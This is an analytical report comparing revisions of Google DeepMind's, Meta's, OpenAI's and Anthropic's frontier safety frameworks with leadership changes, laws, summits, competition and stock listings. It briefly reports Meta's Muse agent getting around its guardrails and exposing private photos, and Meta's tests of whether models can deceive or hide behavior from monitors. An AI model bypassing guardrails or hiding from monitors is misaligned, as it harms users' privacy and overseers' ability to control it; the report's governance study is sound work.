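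*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes version 3.0 as expanding the framework's coverage of misalignment. That description has some basis, because the company now had to review a safety case before using a model widely inside Google if the model had crossed an AI research threshold. A model used to build other models could do damage without being released to the public.

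Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the first misalignment level a Tracked Capability Level, a new kind of threshold for significant but less than severe harm. Google DeepMind now commits to assessing the misalignment risk periodically when a model reaches this level, and to adding safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable. Version 3.1 also drops the second level, for models that monitoring can't catch, but the changelog lists only that the company merged misalignment with AI research.

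Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for weapons, cyber and manipulation to level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, considered the update an improvement but found the new governance section "thin". That section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name any body that conducts them, whereas version 2.0 named three councils.

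The changelog leaves out some loosening:

- Under version 3.0, a new version of a model needed another risk assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind must also believe that those capabilities could undermine its case for the model's safety.
- The company can now skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if a governance body accepts the risk.
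- It used to promise to *update* the framework at least once a year and now promises only to *review* it.

All three revisions therefore count as mixed. They came at fairly regular intervals of 263, 230 and 207 days.

### Who leads safety, and who leads the lab

Google DeepMind named the five people who developed version 2.0 of its framework: Lewis Ho, Celine Smith, Claudia van der Salm, Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah. They worked under nine leaders, including Dragan, King, Dafoe and Hassabis. The documents for versions 3.0 and 3.1 list no authors.

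Mostly the same people announced versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework. Dragan and King signed both announcements. Four Flynn, another of the nine leaders, signed the version 3.0 announcement and Dafoe did not, but that doesn't show that Dafoe changed jobs. King was still vice president of responsibility in February 2026, when *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) described the company's wider safety work. The promise to stop became weaker while at least two of the same leaders stayed involved, much as Anthropic loosened its policy without a known change of officer.

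Nolan (2026) reported on 5 August that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind to become the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Press reports that call him the head of Google DeepMind therefore describe his job correctly, but his title is senior vice president, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

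Hassabis said in a post that AGI felt close and that he wanted time for "the big picture" (quoted in Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*). Nolan (2026) gave a less flattering background in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) also found two competing explanations of why Hassabis had stepped back.

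The change may have been smaller than it looked. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day. An earlier appointment supports this. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect in June 2025, a role reporting directly to Pichai, while Kavukcuoglu continued to report to Hassabis as chief technology officer. Some authority had therefore shifted 103 days before version 3.0.

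Head of the lab is not a safety post, so neither change belongs on the main list. The August handover would belong there if it also changed who supervises the safety teams. Pichai's public summary of Kavukcuoglu's job, which covers model development, research and the Gemini teams, doesn't make clear whether it did.

A second change that August could matter more. 0dev's *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* claims that Google is moving a 90-person team from DeepMind to Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff reportedly fear that the team will lose its independence and its access to the people who build models. 0dev is a little-known site, so the transfer shouldn't go on the main list until Google or a major news outlet confirms it. If the report is accurate, the move would reverse Google's April 2024 decision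 to bring related work into the lab.

### Was Google building capacity?

Google created Dragan's organization shortly before publishing its first framework, possibly because it wanted people who could write the framework and carry it out. But the company may have been drafting the framework before Dragan arrived, or it may have created the organization mainly in response to criticism that Gemini produced deceptive content, which is how TechCrunch presented it.

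Some evidence supports the first explanation. Dragan helped announce version 1.0 and helped lead the work on version 2.0. By February 2025, roughly the deadline it had set, Google DeepMind wrote that it had applied the framework to Gemini 2.0. However, this is the company's own account, and it doesn't show whether the new organization was responsible, since teams that existed before the reorganization could have done the same tests.

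Staff numbers from before and after each merger would show whether Google hired more safety researchers or moved existing ones to a new department. Figures on the computing power available to these researchers would also be useful. Dated test records would show whether testing became more frequent or more thorough, and those from the first few months could be compared with the timetable in version 1.0. Early drafts could show who started the framework and when. The best evidence would be a launch that the safety staff delayed or changed, since a team can grow without gaining influence over releases.

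Former employees often explain the reasons for changes like these, as Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI. They have said little about Google DeepMind's safety changes, so the stated motives come mostly from executives announcing their own decisions. Staff may have disagreed with those decisions without complaining publicly. Reporters can question someone who resigns, but a researcher who loses influence in a transfer may stay and say nothing.

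## How do Meta's reorganizations line up with its Frontier AI Framework?

Meta reorganized its AI staff several times between 2023 and 2025, but most of the changes concerned general research or product responsibility, not catastrophic risk. It published its first Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. On 8 April 2026, the day it released its Muse Spark model, it replaced that document with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 is the only reorganization that could plausibly have led to the revision.

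| Date | Change | What it concerned | On the main list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 19 November 2023 | Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team | Product responsibility | No |
| 2025 | Joelle Pineau leaves the FAIR research laboratory | General research | No |
| 2025 | Meta reportedly automates many product risk reviews | Product responsibility | No |
| 30 June 2025 | Meta forms Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang | All AI work | Borderline |
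| July 2025 | Scale AI's head of research joins to work on alignment and safety | Possibly catastrophic risk | Borderline |
| Autumn 2025 | Layoffs in the AI organization | Mostly general research and products | No |
| Late 2025 | Yann LeCun leaves | General research | No |
| By 7 April 2026 | Meta has a Director of Alignment and Risk | Catastrophic risk | Yes, but the start date is unknown |

### Which changes concerned catastrophic risk?

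The breakup of the Responsible AI team doesn't meet the test for the main list, though it looks like the closure of a safety team, because the team's main job was product responsibility. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an account of an earlier reshuffle, gives the team's aim as reducing bias in the company's models. In that reshuffle, Meta placed the team under a department that makes tools for nonprofits. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) described the team more broadly, as mainly responsible for preventing harm from Meta's AI projects, a description that could include severe harm.

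Most members of Meta's Responsible AI team moved to the generative AI team, and the others moved to AI infrastructure. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. Meta split up the team at least 442 days before the company had a framework, so the split could not have weakened one. At most, it affected who was available to help write the first version.

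Pineau and LeCun were research leaders. LeCun still worked at Meta in late July 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, had become the new organization's chief scientist. LeCun was well known for doubting that AI poses a catastrophic risk, so Meta probably did not lose a defender of strict rules when he left.

The risk reviews are harder to classify. They check new products for problems such as privacy violations, but the 2026 framework also relies on a "mandatory risk review process" for launches across the company. Automating such reviews would change practice rather than safety leadership, but it could weaken the process even if the framework's text stayed the same.

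Meta Superintelligence Labs took in all of Meta's existing AI teams, including FAIR and the Llama developers, according to The Decoder's *Meta founds Superintelligence Labs with top acquisitions from OpenAI and Google*. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang, the former chief executive of the data-labeling company Scale AI, became Meta's first chief AI officer. The reorganization would belong on the main list if one of those teams worked mainly on catastrophic risk, because that team's reporting line would have changed. Meta's framework at the time did not name such a team, so the reorganization remains a borderline case.

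Meta divided the organization into four teams on 19 August 2025, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Wang led TBD Lab, which developed the Llama models, and Rob Fergus led FAIR.

TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) reported that Scale AI's vice president of research had followed Wang to Meta to work on alignment and safety. The digest gives the name as "Summer U", apparently a misspelling of Summer Yue. A podcast digest is a weak source, and this one doesn't say whether the new hire would lead a team.

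### How the first framework worked

Meta built its framework around outcomes, whereas other developers often start from what a model can do. According to the text in the AGORA database, Meta (2025) first chose catastrophes it wanted to prevent, then wrote "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. It identified the abilities a model would need for each scenario and tested for those abilities. One outcome was the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with little skill. In one scenario for this outcome, a small group learns enough to complete complex laboratory work, and the abilities to test for include graduate-level knowledge and explaining technical material to a layperson.

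An outcome had to meet four criteria to be included, similar to the five OpenAI later adopted. One was that existing tools did not already make it possible. The framework covered three cyber outcomes (breaking into well-defended company networks, finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and large-scale fraud) and three chemical and biological ones.

A model was High if it gave significant help towards a threat scenario without making the scenario possible. Meta would not release it, would limit access to a core research team, and would work to reduce the risk to Moderate. A model was Critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that model, and if Meta could not mitigate the risk. The rule for Critical models was "Stop development".

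Under this rule, a Critical rating could lead Meta to revise the framework itself. Meta would pause while it looked for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and classify the model again, possibly as High.

The AGORA copy is labeled "Version 1.1", but Meta's change log lists only an initial version of 3 February 2025 and version 2.0. Meta may have made a small edit without recording it, but nothing shows that a duty changed, so the main count includes only one revision, version 2.0.

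### What version 2.0 changed

The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates version 2.0 to 7 April 2026. Meta announced it the next day, 429 days after the first framework.

| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyber; chemical and biological | Adds loss of control | Tightening |
| Models covered | Those more capable than the most advanced models, in the glossary's definition | Also those likely to beat Meta's own models in a risk area, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Tightening |
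| Reaching Critical | Release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk | The same, or further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario | Tightening |
| Developing a Critical model | Stop until Meta has identified adequate mitigations | Continue only with validated safeguards | Mixed |
| Releasing a High model | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to Moderate | Release once validated safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate | Unclear |
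| Access to a High model | Core research team only | "Heightened access controls" | Loosening |
| Publication | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each closed or open frontier release; a model spec | Tightening |
| Updates | No schedule | At least every 12 months | Tightening |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous" and did not mention the end of the "Stop" rule. Meta does report it in the change log, which makes the log more candid than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. But Meta promises in version 2.0 to justify each modification, and the log only describes what changed.

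The new labels make the difference at the High level look larger than it is. Under the first framework, staff already had to reduce the risk to Moderate, where the rule was "Release", so Meta could presumably have released a model with good enough safeguards.

The Critical rule is harder to judge. Under the old text, Meta could resume development once it had identified adequate mitigations. Under the new text, it must have defined, implemented and validated them, which is a stricter condition. Meta also says that the security a Critical model needs is "functionally incompatible" with active development, so a halt may be unavoidable in practice. Yet the summary table in the same document requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", without defining acceptable. Meta also loosened the rule by replacing an explicit promise to stop with conditions that it interprets itself.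 The Future of Life Institute counted Meta among the companies that had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause.

The first version of the framework compared Meta's models with existing tools, which could include rivals' models. A rival's release could therefore make Meta's models appear to add less risk. Version 2.0 compares them with a world without general-purpose AI, so rivals' releases no longer have that effect. The change log does not mention this tightening.

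#### Tests with numbers

In 2025, Meta wrote that the science of testing was too weak for fixed numerical limits, but Version 2.0 of its framework contains several. In cybersecurity, a model stays at Moderate or lower if it scores under 75% in every category of a set of simple hacking puzzles. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated High until Meta has run harder tests. The score is the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, a model reaches 75% when 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.75, or when *p* is about 13%, so the test is quite sensitive.

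The standards for safeguards are less demanding. BioTIER tests whether a model refuses requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. For models above Moderate, Meta's example standard is a refusal or safe answer to at least 80% of requests, and 40% "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical set. If the second figure means that 40% of requests must get a refusal or safe answer under every attack tested, up to 60% could get an unsafe answer under at least one attack. This fits badly with the "reliable refusal" that Meta requires in the same passage, though Meta says it may raise the standard for riskier models.

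For loss of control, Meta examines the risk of losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment or to monitor it afterwards. Meta tests a model more closely if it can consistently do software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or if it passes either of two tests of deceptive ability. Meta then checks, for instance, whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer or hide its behavior from monitors. Meta also promises to assess the risk from models it uses internally and to send summaries to the authorities "as appropriate".

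Meta said it had tested Muse Spark under the updated framework (Fortune, 2026) and concluded that the model lacked the autonomous abilities needed for loss of control. But Meta published the updated framework and the first results under it on the same day, so outsiders can't tell whether it set the limits before it saw the results.

### Who signs off

In the first framework, an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Version 2.0 gives that responsibility to the chief AI officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Together they assign each model's pre-safeguard risk level and confirm updates to the framework. The director carries out the risk assessments, writes the preparedness reports and answers to the chief AI officer.

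The text is inconsistent about who makes the final decision. One passage lets either the chief AI officer or the director approve a deployment, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Under the second passage, the director can't release a model alone, but it isn't clear that the director can block one.

Naming the posts makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it also concentrates authority in Wang, who leads the organization that builds the models. Critics raised a similar concern about OpenAI's merger of safety and research. Meta's framework offers some protection. The chief AI officer must give the director enough staff, money and computing power, and employees can report violations anonymously, with reports going to an internal governance group as well as to the two officers. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework doesn't require the board to approve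 a release or a revision.

Wang's appointment still doesn't belong on the main list, because his post covers all of Meta's AI work and the framework in force when he took it in June 2025 did not mention the post. The director's post clearly qualifies, but the framework doesn't name the director or give a start date.

### The delayed Muse agent

On 15 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) makes clear that the delayed product was a personal agent, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called it an AI model. The model, Muse Spark, had come out in April.

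Meta's AI agent Muse can send emails and make payments on a person's behalf, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had put off its release in April to make it more secure. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September. During the delay, Meta hired three founders of the security company Virtue AI, as Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported. Even so, in the week of the launch, an employee reported that the agent had got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private photos.

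The delay is evidence that Meta will hold back a product, but the known problems concerned personal data and account security. Shah referred to a "minimum bar" for releasing the agent and did not mention the framework's thresholds. The delay therefore doesn't show how Meta would treat a model rated High or Critical.

Zuckerberg used it to argue that each company can set a safe pace for itself, because people won't want agents that disobey them and companies are liable for harm. The first incentive works well when the user is the victim, but is much weaker when the user wants the harm, as someone planning a biological attack would. Liability is of limited use against a catastrophe larger than a company could pay for.

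### Did the 2025 reorganization lead to the revision?

Meta published version 2.0 of the framework 282 days after it formed Superintelligence Labs. The sign-off rules are better evidence of a link than the timing. They give the final decision to the chief AI officer, a post that Wang was the first to hold, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*. Meta could hardly have given that post the decision before June 2025, so the reorganization must have shaped at least this part of the text.

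The reorganization may also have influenced when Meta released the new framework. In April 2026, Meta said it had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems, which would put the start at about July 2025, just after Wang arrived. Meta released the framework with Muse Spark, the model that resulted from this work. A new management team preparing its first major model would have had reason to replace rules it hadn't written.

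None of this explains why Meta dropped "Stop". Wang may have wanted fewer limits on development, but the drafters could also have concluded that the old label was misleading, since the text already let development resume. An early draft, or an account from someone who worked on it, could help decide between these explanations. The new staff might also be responsible for the stricter parts. Someone hired to work on alignment would be an obvious choice to write the section on loss of control, though Meta has not said who wrote it.

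No catastrophic-risk leader is known to have left Meta between the two versions. This counts only slightly against the idea that departures allow companies to loosen their rules, because the first framework named no such leader and outsiders might not have recognized one who left. Version 2.0 partly solves that problem by specifying the role of Director of Alignment and Risk. If the director leaves, the departure will belong on the main list, provided Meta tells the public who held the job.

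## What else could explain when the frameworks changed?

Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, and Google DeepMind published version 2 of its own the next day. No safety leader seems to have left either company in the weeks before. In May 2024, Google and Meta had both promised to publish a framework in time for an AI summit in France, which took place in Paris the week after these releases. The summit probably explains the timing better than anything that happened inside the companies.

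An outside pressure creates a false link between departures and revisions only if it affects both, which makes it a confounder. A summit deadline can bring a revision forward without making anyone resign, so a departure would be no more likely near the deadline than in any other month. But if a model is close to a dangerous capability, the company may rewrite its rules in the same month that its overworked head of safety resigns. Departures and revisions would then tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

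| Pressure | Could it change a revision's date? | Could it change the direction? | Could it change who leaves or joins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit deadline | Yes | Very little | Appointments, possibly |
| New law | Yes | Yes, either way | Appointments more than exits |
| Model close to a threshold | Yes | Yes, either way | Yes |
| Competition | Mainly when a rival does something new | Yes, mostly towards loosening | Yes |
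| Fundraising or a stock listing | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

A deadline could also lead a company to draft a revision that someone then quits over, in which case the revision did cause the departure.

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced on 21 May, covered sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the summit in France. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached them, which in the extreme case meant not developing or deploying the model at all. Companies could change their approach later but had to explain why publicly.

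The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and of the four companies, only Meta did not yet have a framework. Google DeepMind had published version 1.0 of its framework four days before the announcement. Meta (2025) itself linked its framework to the commitments, describing it as "in line with the commitment we made."

The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind. When it announced version 2, it called the Seoul commitments an important step but didn't mention the deadline. Tom Lue, its general counsel, told Semafor that the company updated the framework because models were gaining abilities by doing more computation while they answered a question, and because AI agents were beginning to appear. These changes could also explain why version 2 dropped the fixed testing timetable, since a schedule based on training can miss abilities that appear later. In 2024, Google DeepMind had also aimed to have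 the framework working by early 2025, so it might have published a new version around then even without the summit.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish revisions in time for the Paris summit. On 7 February, OpenAI (2025) linked its coming revision to another promise made in Seoul, to keep reviewing its "internal accountability and governance frameworks". It also hoped to use insights from the summit in the final text.

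*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that several more companies would publish within a week to appear to meet the deadline. xAI published a framework in February. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon between Meta and xAI, so if the list is in date order, all six published that month. The prediction came before most of these frameworks, which makes it better evidence about timing than an explanation written afterwards. It is still a guess that the companies mainly cared about appearances.

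#### A shared date, but different rules

The deadline doesn't explain what Meta and Google DeepMind wrote. Meta promised to stop developing any model it rated Critical, while Google DeepMind weakened its earlier promise to pause.

Meta's rule fits the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks can't be kept within the thresholds. Google DeepMind's new wording moved further from that promise only days before the summit. The deadline may explain why Google DeepMind published that week, but it can't explain why the company weakened this clause. An earlier draft, or an account from one of the five people who developed version 2, would be much better evidence of why the clause changed.

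By then, France had also rebranded the summit as an "AI Action Summit", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British security think tank. OpenAI described the summit's wider focus as opportunities and innovation. Companies may therefore have expected less scrutiny of their frameworks than the Seoul announcement had suggested.

No known departure resulted from the deadline. The Seoul commitments could have influenced appointments, though, because they ask companies to assign roles and responsibilities. Sandhini Agarwal started leading OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in about mid-February, roughly a week after OpenAI mentioned its promise to review governance. However, OpenAI cited that promise to explain the revision, not the appointment.

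### Laws in Europe, California and New York

| Rule | Date | Some of its requirements | Revisions that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025 | Base decisions on whether risks are acceptable; assign responsibility for risk at every level | Google DeepMind 3.0, after 74 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes | Anthropic 3.0, after 54 days; Meta 2.0, after 96; Google DeepMind 3.1, after 106 |
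| New York's RAISE Act | In force 1 January 2027 | Developers must register from November 2026 | None yet |

The dates for the RAISE Act come from WXXI News (October 2026) and Mondaq (April 2026). The law may influence OpenAI's next framework, but its start date can't explain any revision published so far. Williams and Freund point out that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three sets of rules. The laws are therefore unlikely to explain the earliest frameworks.

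OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of the EU code's safety chapter, according to METR's overview of the new rules (2026). Meta declined to sign, according to *Frontier Models* from AI Governance Handbook, a little-known website that also gives the code's publication date. The requirements in the table come from a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

The EU code may have influenced Google DeepMind's decision to add harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework. A year after dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly for the code. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have given the code as its reason, so this is an inference from the two companies' similar choices.

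#### What SB 53 changed

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies its framework rules to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a "material modification" to their framework. This makes revisions since January 2026 somewhat easier to date. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define a material modification, so companies have some room to decide which edits count.

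Several company documents share wording or figures with the law:

- Meta plans to let employees report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. The law's whistleblower rules use the same phrase.
- OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm, and the law uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk.
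- Google DeepMind used to promise a yearly update. Version 3.1 promises a yearly review, which is closer to the law's requirement to review the framework and update it "as appropriate".

These similarities are better evidence of the law's influence than closeness in time is. Meta's phrase in particular is unlikely to be a coincidence. The law probably affected some of the frameworks' content, but that doesn't explain when they changed. Meta published version 2.0 more than three months after the law took effect, shortly before it released Muse Spark.

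The law could make a framework stricter or looser. It requires companies to cover subjects they might otherwise have left out, such as the risks from models used only inside the company. But it lets companies decide how demanding their rules should be, and they can face a penalty for breaking those rules, so their lawyers might prefer vaguer promises.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) may have given it a legal reason to do so, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published on 19 December, announced a separate framework for the law, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would not by itself break that framework. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it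 makes them, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic could have worried that a promise it no longer expected to keep would count as misleading, but it did not give this as a reason.

OpenAI also wrote a separate document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google DeepMind did not, and Meta put similar rules into its main framework. If the law influenced revisions, its effects should therefore be easiest to find in those two companies' frameworks. Both companies published new versions in April 2026, ten days apart, while OpenAI left the Preparedness Framework unchanged. This fits the explanation, but Anthropic also updated its main policy twice that month despite having a separate document.

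Sources disagree about the date of version 1.1 of Meta's framework, so its timing is weak evidence that another event prompted it. The Future of Life Institute's comparison dates it to 14 July 2025, four days after the EU code came out and two weeks after Meta formed Superintelligence Labs. AGORA dates it to February, before both events. Nothing shows that this version changed a duty.

#### Could the laws affect staff?

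The EU code requires signatories to assign responsibility for severe risks, and SB 53 requires companies to describe their internal governance. Either rule could lead a company to create a safety post and revise its framework at about the same time. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk post may be an example, although SB 53 doesn't require a company to name one responsible officer.

SB 53's effect on departures is harder to predict. The law protects employees who report certain dangers to the authorities or to managers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. Some people might stay and report a problem instead of resigning over it. The protections don't extend to telling a newspaper, so they may not make public complaints much more common.

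### Models close to a threshold

A model approaching a threshold is a more plausible confounder than a summit or a law, because it can affect both the framework and the safety staff. The company may have to define a safeguard it had left for later, or may find that an old rule would be expensive to follow. Safety staff also have more work and more reason to argue about whether the company is ready. In his 2024 resignation statement, Jan Leike complained about how OpenAI was preparing for its next generations of models.

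Companies have said that more capable models led them to revise their frameworks. Lue gave this explanation for Google DeepMind's version 2, and OpenAI gave similar reasons for its own version 2 and for the changes it promised in August 2026. These statements are useful, but a company would probably rather talk about its powerful new models than about internal disagreement.

Developers now release models so often that a model is nearly always approaching some threshold. A good test of whether a model prompted a revision is whether the revision changes a rule that the model was about to trigger. Anthropic's version 2.2 meets this test because it changed a security standard eight days before the company first had to apply it. OpenAI's promised revision could also meet it if it completes the standard for Critical safeguards, since OpenAI has already rated Astra Critical.

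Astra might also help explain OpenAI's July reorganization, which came too early to be a response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was probably already developing Astra in July, since by 7 August it had enough test results to worry about a Critical rating. OpenAI's plan to bring safety closer to model development would be consistent with concern about Astra, but Mark Chen's memo, as reported, did not mention the model.

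The press has not separated these causes very well. The Next Web wrote in a headline that the rewrite came "after the Hugging Face breach", and in the same article's short description that it came after Astra neared a critical threshold. Both events did come before the rewrite, but neither statement is evidence of what caused it.

### Competition between developers

Competition explains the direction of a revision better than its date, because the companies were competing throughout this period. But a rival's new policy can prompt a revision at a particular time. Anthropic broadened its escape clause for rivals' behavior in October 2024. Google DeepMind made its safeguards partly dependent on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added its rival-release clause that April. The companies may have copied one another or responded separately to the same pressure.

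Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, and Meta replaced its "Stop" rule 42 days later. The timing is only weak evidence of the copying that Williams and Freund had feared, because Meta also promised more public reporting and may have started drafting before Anthropic's announcement.

The evidence that competition matters to Anthropic is fairly strong, because the company has said so in its policy. Williams and Freund largely accept its argument, but think it has campaigned less for regulation than it should if it really believes that one company can't solve the problem alone. This is a reason not to rely entirely on the company's account, though it doesn't mean the argument is insincere.

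Competition can make rules stricter. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and Anthropic can adopt them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcomed this as support for a "race to the top".

Competition affects staff as well. Leike and John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro later moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. A company under pressure to release products may also give its safety teams less time or computing power. Competition could therefore cause both departures and looser rules without either causing the other, although it would rarely explain why they happened in a particular few weeks.

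### Fundraising and stock listings

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public. Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages were about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could get ahead of safety.

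Pressure from investors could weaken or strengthen a safety framework. A promise to stop development may worry them because it threatens revenue. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned that managing safety badly could damage its brand and finances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too, and thought the filing downplayed its willingness to pay for safety. This is one commentator's reading, and it is more about the filing than the framework.

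The dates don't show much of a connection between Anthropic's filing for a listing and its RSP revisions. Anthropic filed 244 days after version 3.0 took effect and 110 days after version 3.4. But companies prepare for a listing well before they file, so investors could have influenced these revisions earlier. To test this, outsiders would need to know when the preparations began and whether anyone working on the listing commented on a draft.

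The evidence at OpenAI is also indirect. TNW inferred a link between a planned listing and the July 2026 division of preparedness work, but OpenAI did not give that explanation. OpenAI promised to revise its framework a few weeks after the division, so the listing could be a confounder, but neither company statements nor public documents establish that it was.

A stock market listing can also affect when people leave. Employees who own shares may stay until they can sell them, and several may then resign within a few months. If this happens at Anthropic, the departures could fall close to a revision of the RSP even if nobody left because of the revision.

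## How often would departures fall close to revisions by chance?

If a company changes its safety leaders often, some of those changes will be close to almost any date, so a departure a few weeks before a framework revision may be a coincidence. To judge whether the timing is unusual, we need the dates from all four companies and an estimate of how many departures would fall that close to a revision by chance.

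### The combined table

The table lists the dated changes on the main list between 1 November 2023 and 5 December 2026, a period of 1,130 days. Where a date is known only to the month, the table shows the gap as a range. OpenAI seems not to have replaced version 2 of its framework by the end of the period, so its last four gaps are minimums.

| Company | Leadership change | Date | Days after previous version | Days before next version | Direction of next version |
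|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sutskever and Leike leave; Superalignment ends | 14–17 May 2024 | 148–151 (beta) | 333–336 (version 2) | Mixed |
| OpenAI | Mądry moves from Preparedness | July 2024 | 196–226 (beta) | 258–288 (version 2) | Mixed |
| OpenAI | Schulman leaves | 1–26 August 2024 | 227–252 (beta) | 232–257 (version 2) | Mixed |
| OpenAI | Brundage leaves; AGI Readiness ends | 23 October 2024 | 310 (beta) | 174 (version 2) | Mixed |
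| OpenAI | Weng leaves | 8 November 2024 | 326 (beta) | 158 (version 2) | Mixed |
| OpenAI | Heidecke takes over safety systems | 15 November–31 December 2024 | 333–379 (beta) | 105–151 (version 2) | Mixed |
| OpenAI | Agarwal takes over the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | About mid-February 2025 | About 424 (beta) | About 60 (version 2) | Mixed |
| OpenAI | Candela leaves Preparedness | About 24 March 2025 | About 462 (beta) | About 22 (version 2) | Mixed |
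| OpenAI | Scandinaro takes over Preparedness | February 2026 | 292–319 (version 2) | At least 280 | None yet |
| OpenAI | Heidecke leaves; safety merges with research | 10 July 2026 | 451 (version 2) | At least 148 | None yet |
| OpenAI | Agarwal leaves | July 2026 | 442–472 (version 2) | At least 127 | None yet |
| OpenAI | Scandinaro changes jobs | End of July 2026 | About 472 (version 2) | At least 127 | None yet |
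| Anthropic | Leike arrives | 28 May 2024 | 252 (1.0) | 140 (2.0) | Mixed |
| Anthropic | Kaplan replaces McCandlish | 15 October 2024 | 392 (1.0) | 0 (2.0) | Mixed |
| Anthropic | Sharma leaves | 9 February 2026 | 271 (2.2) | 15 (3.0) | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind | Dragan takes over AI Safety and Alignment | 21 February 2024 | No earlier version | 86 (1.0) | None (first publication) |
| Meta | A Director of Alignment and Risk is in post | By 7 April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown (2.0) | Mixed |

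Sutskever's and Leike's exits and the end of their team count as one change. Schulman's departure is included because he headed OpenAI's alignment science team until he left, according to Neowin's *One of OpenAI's co-founders departs; company president is taking an extended leave*.

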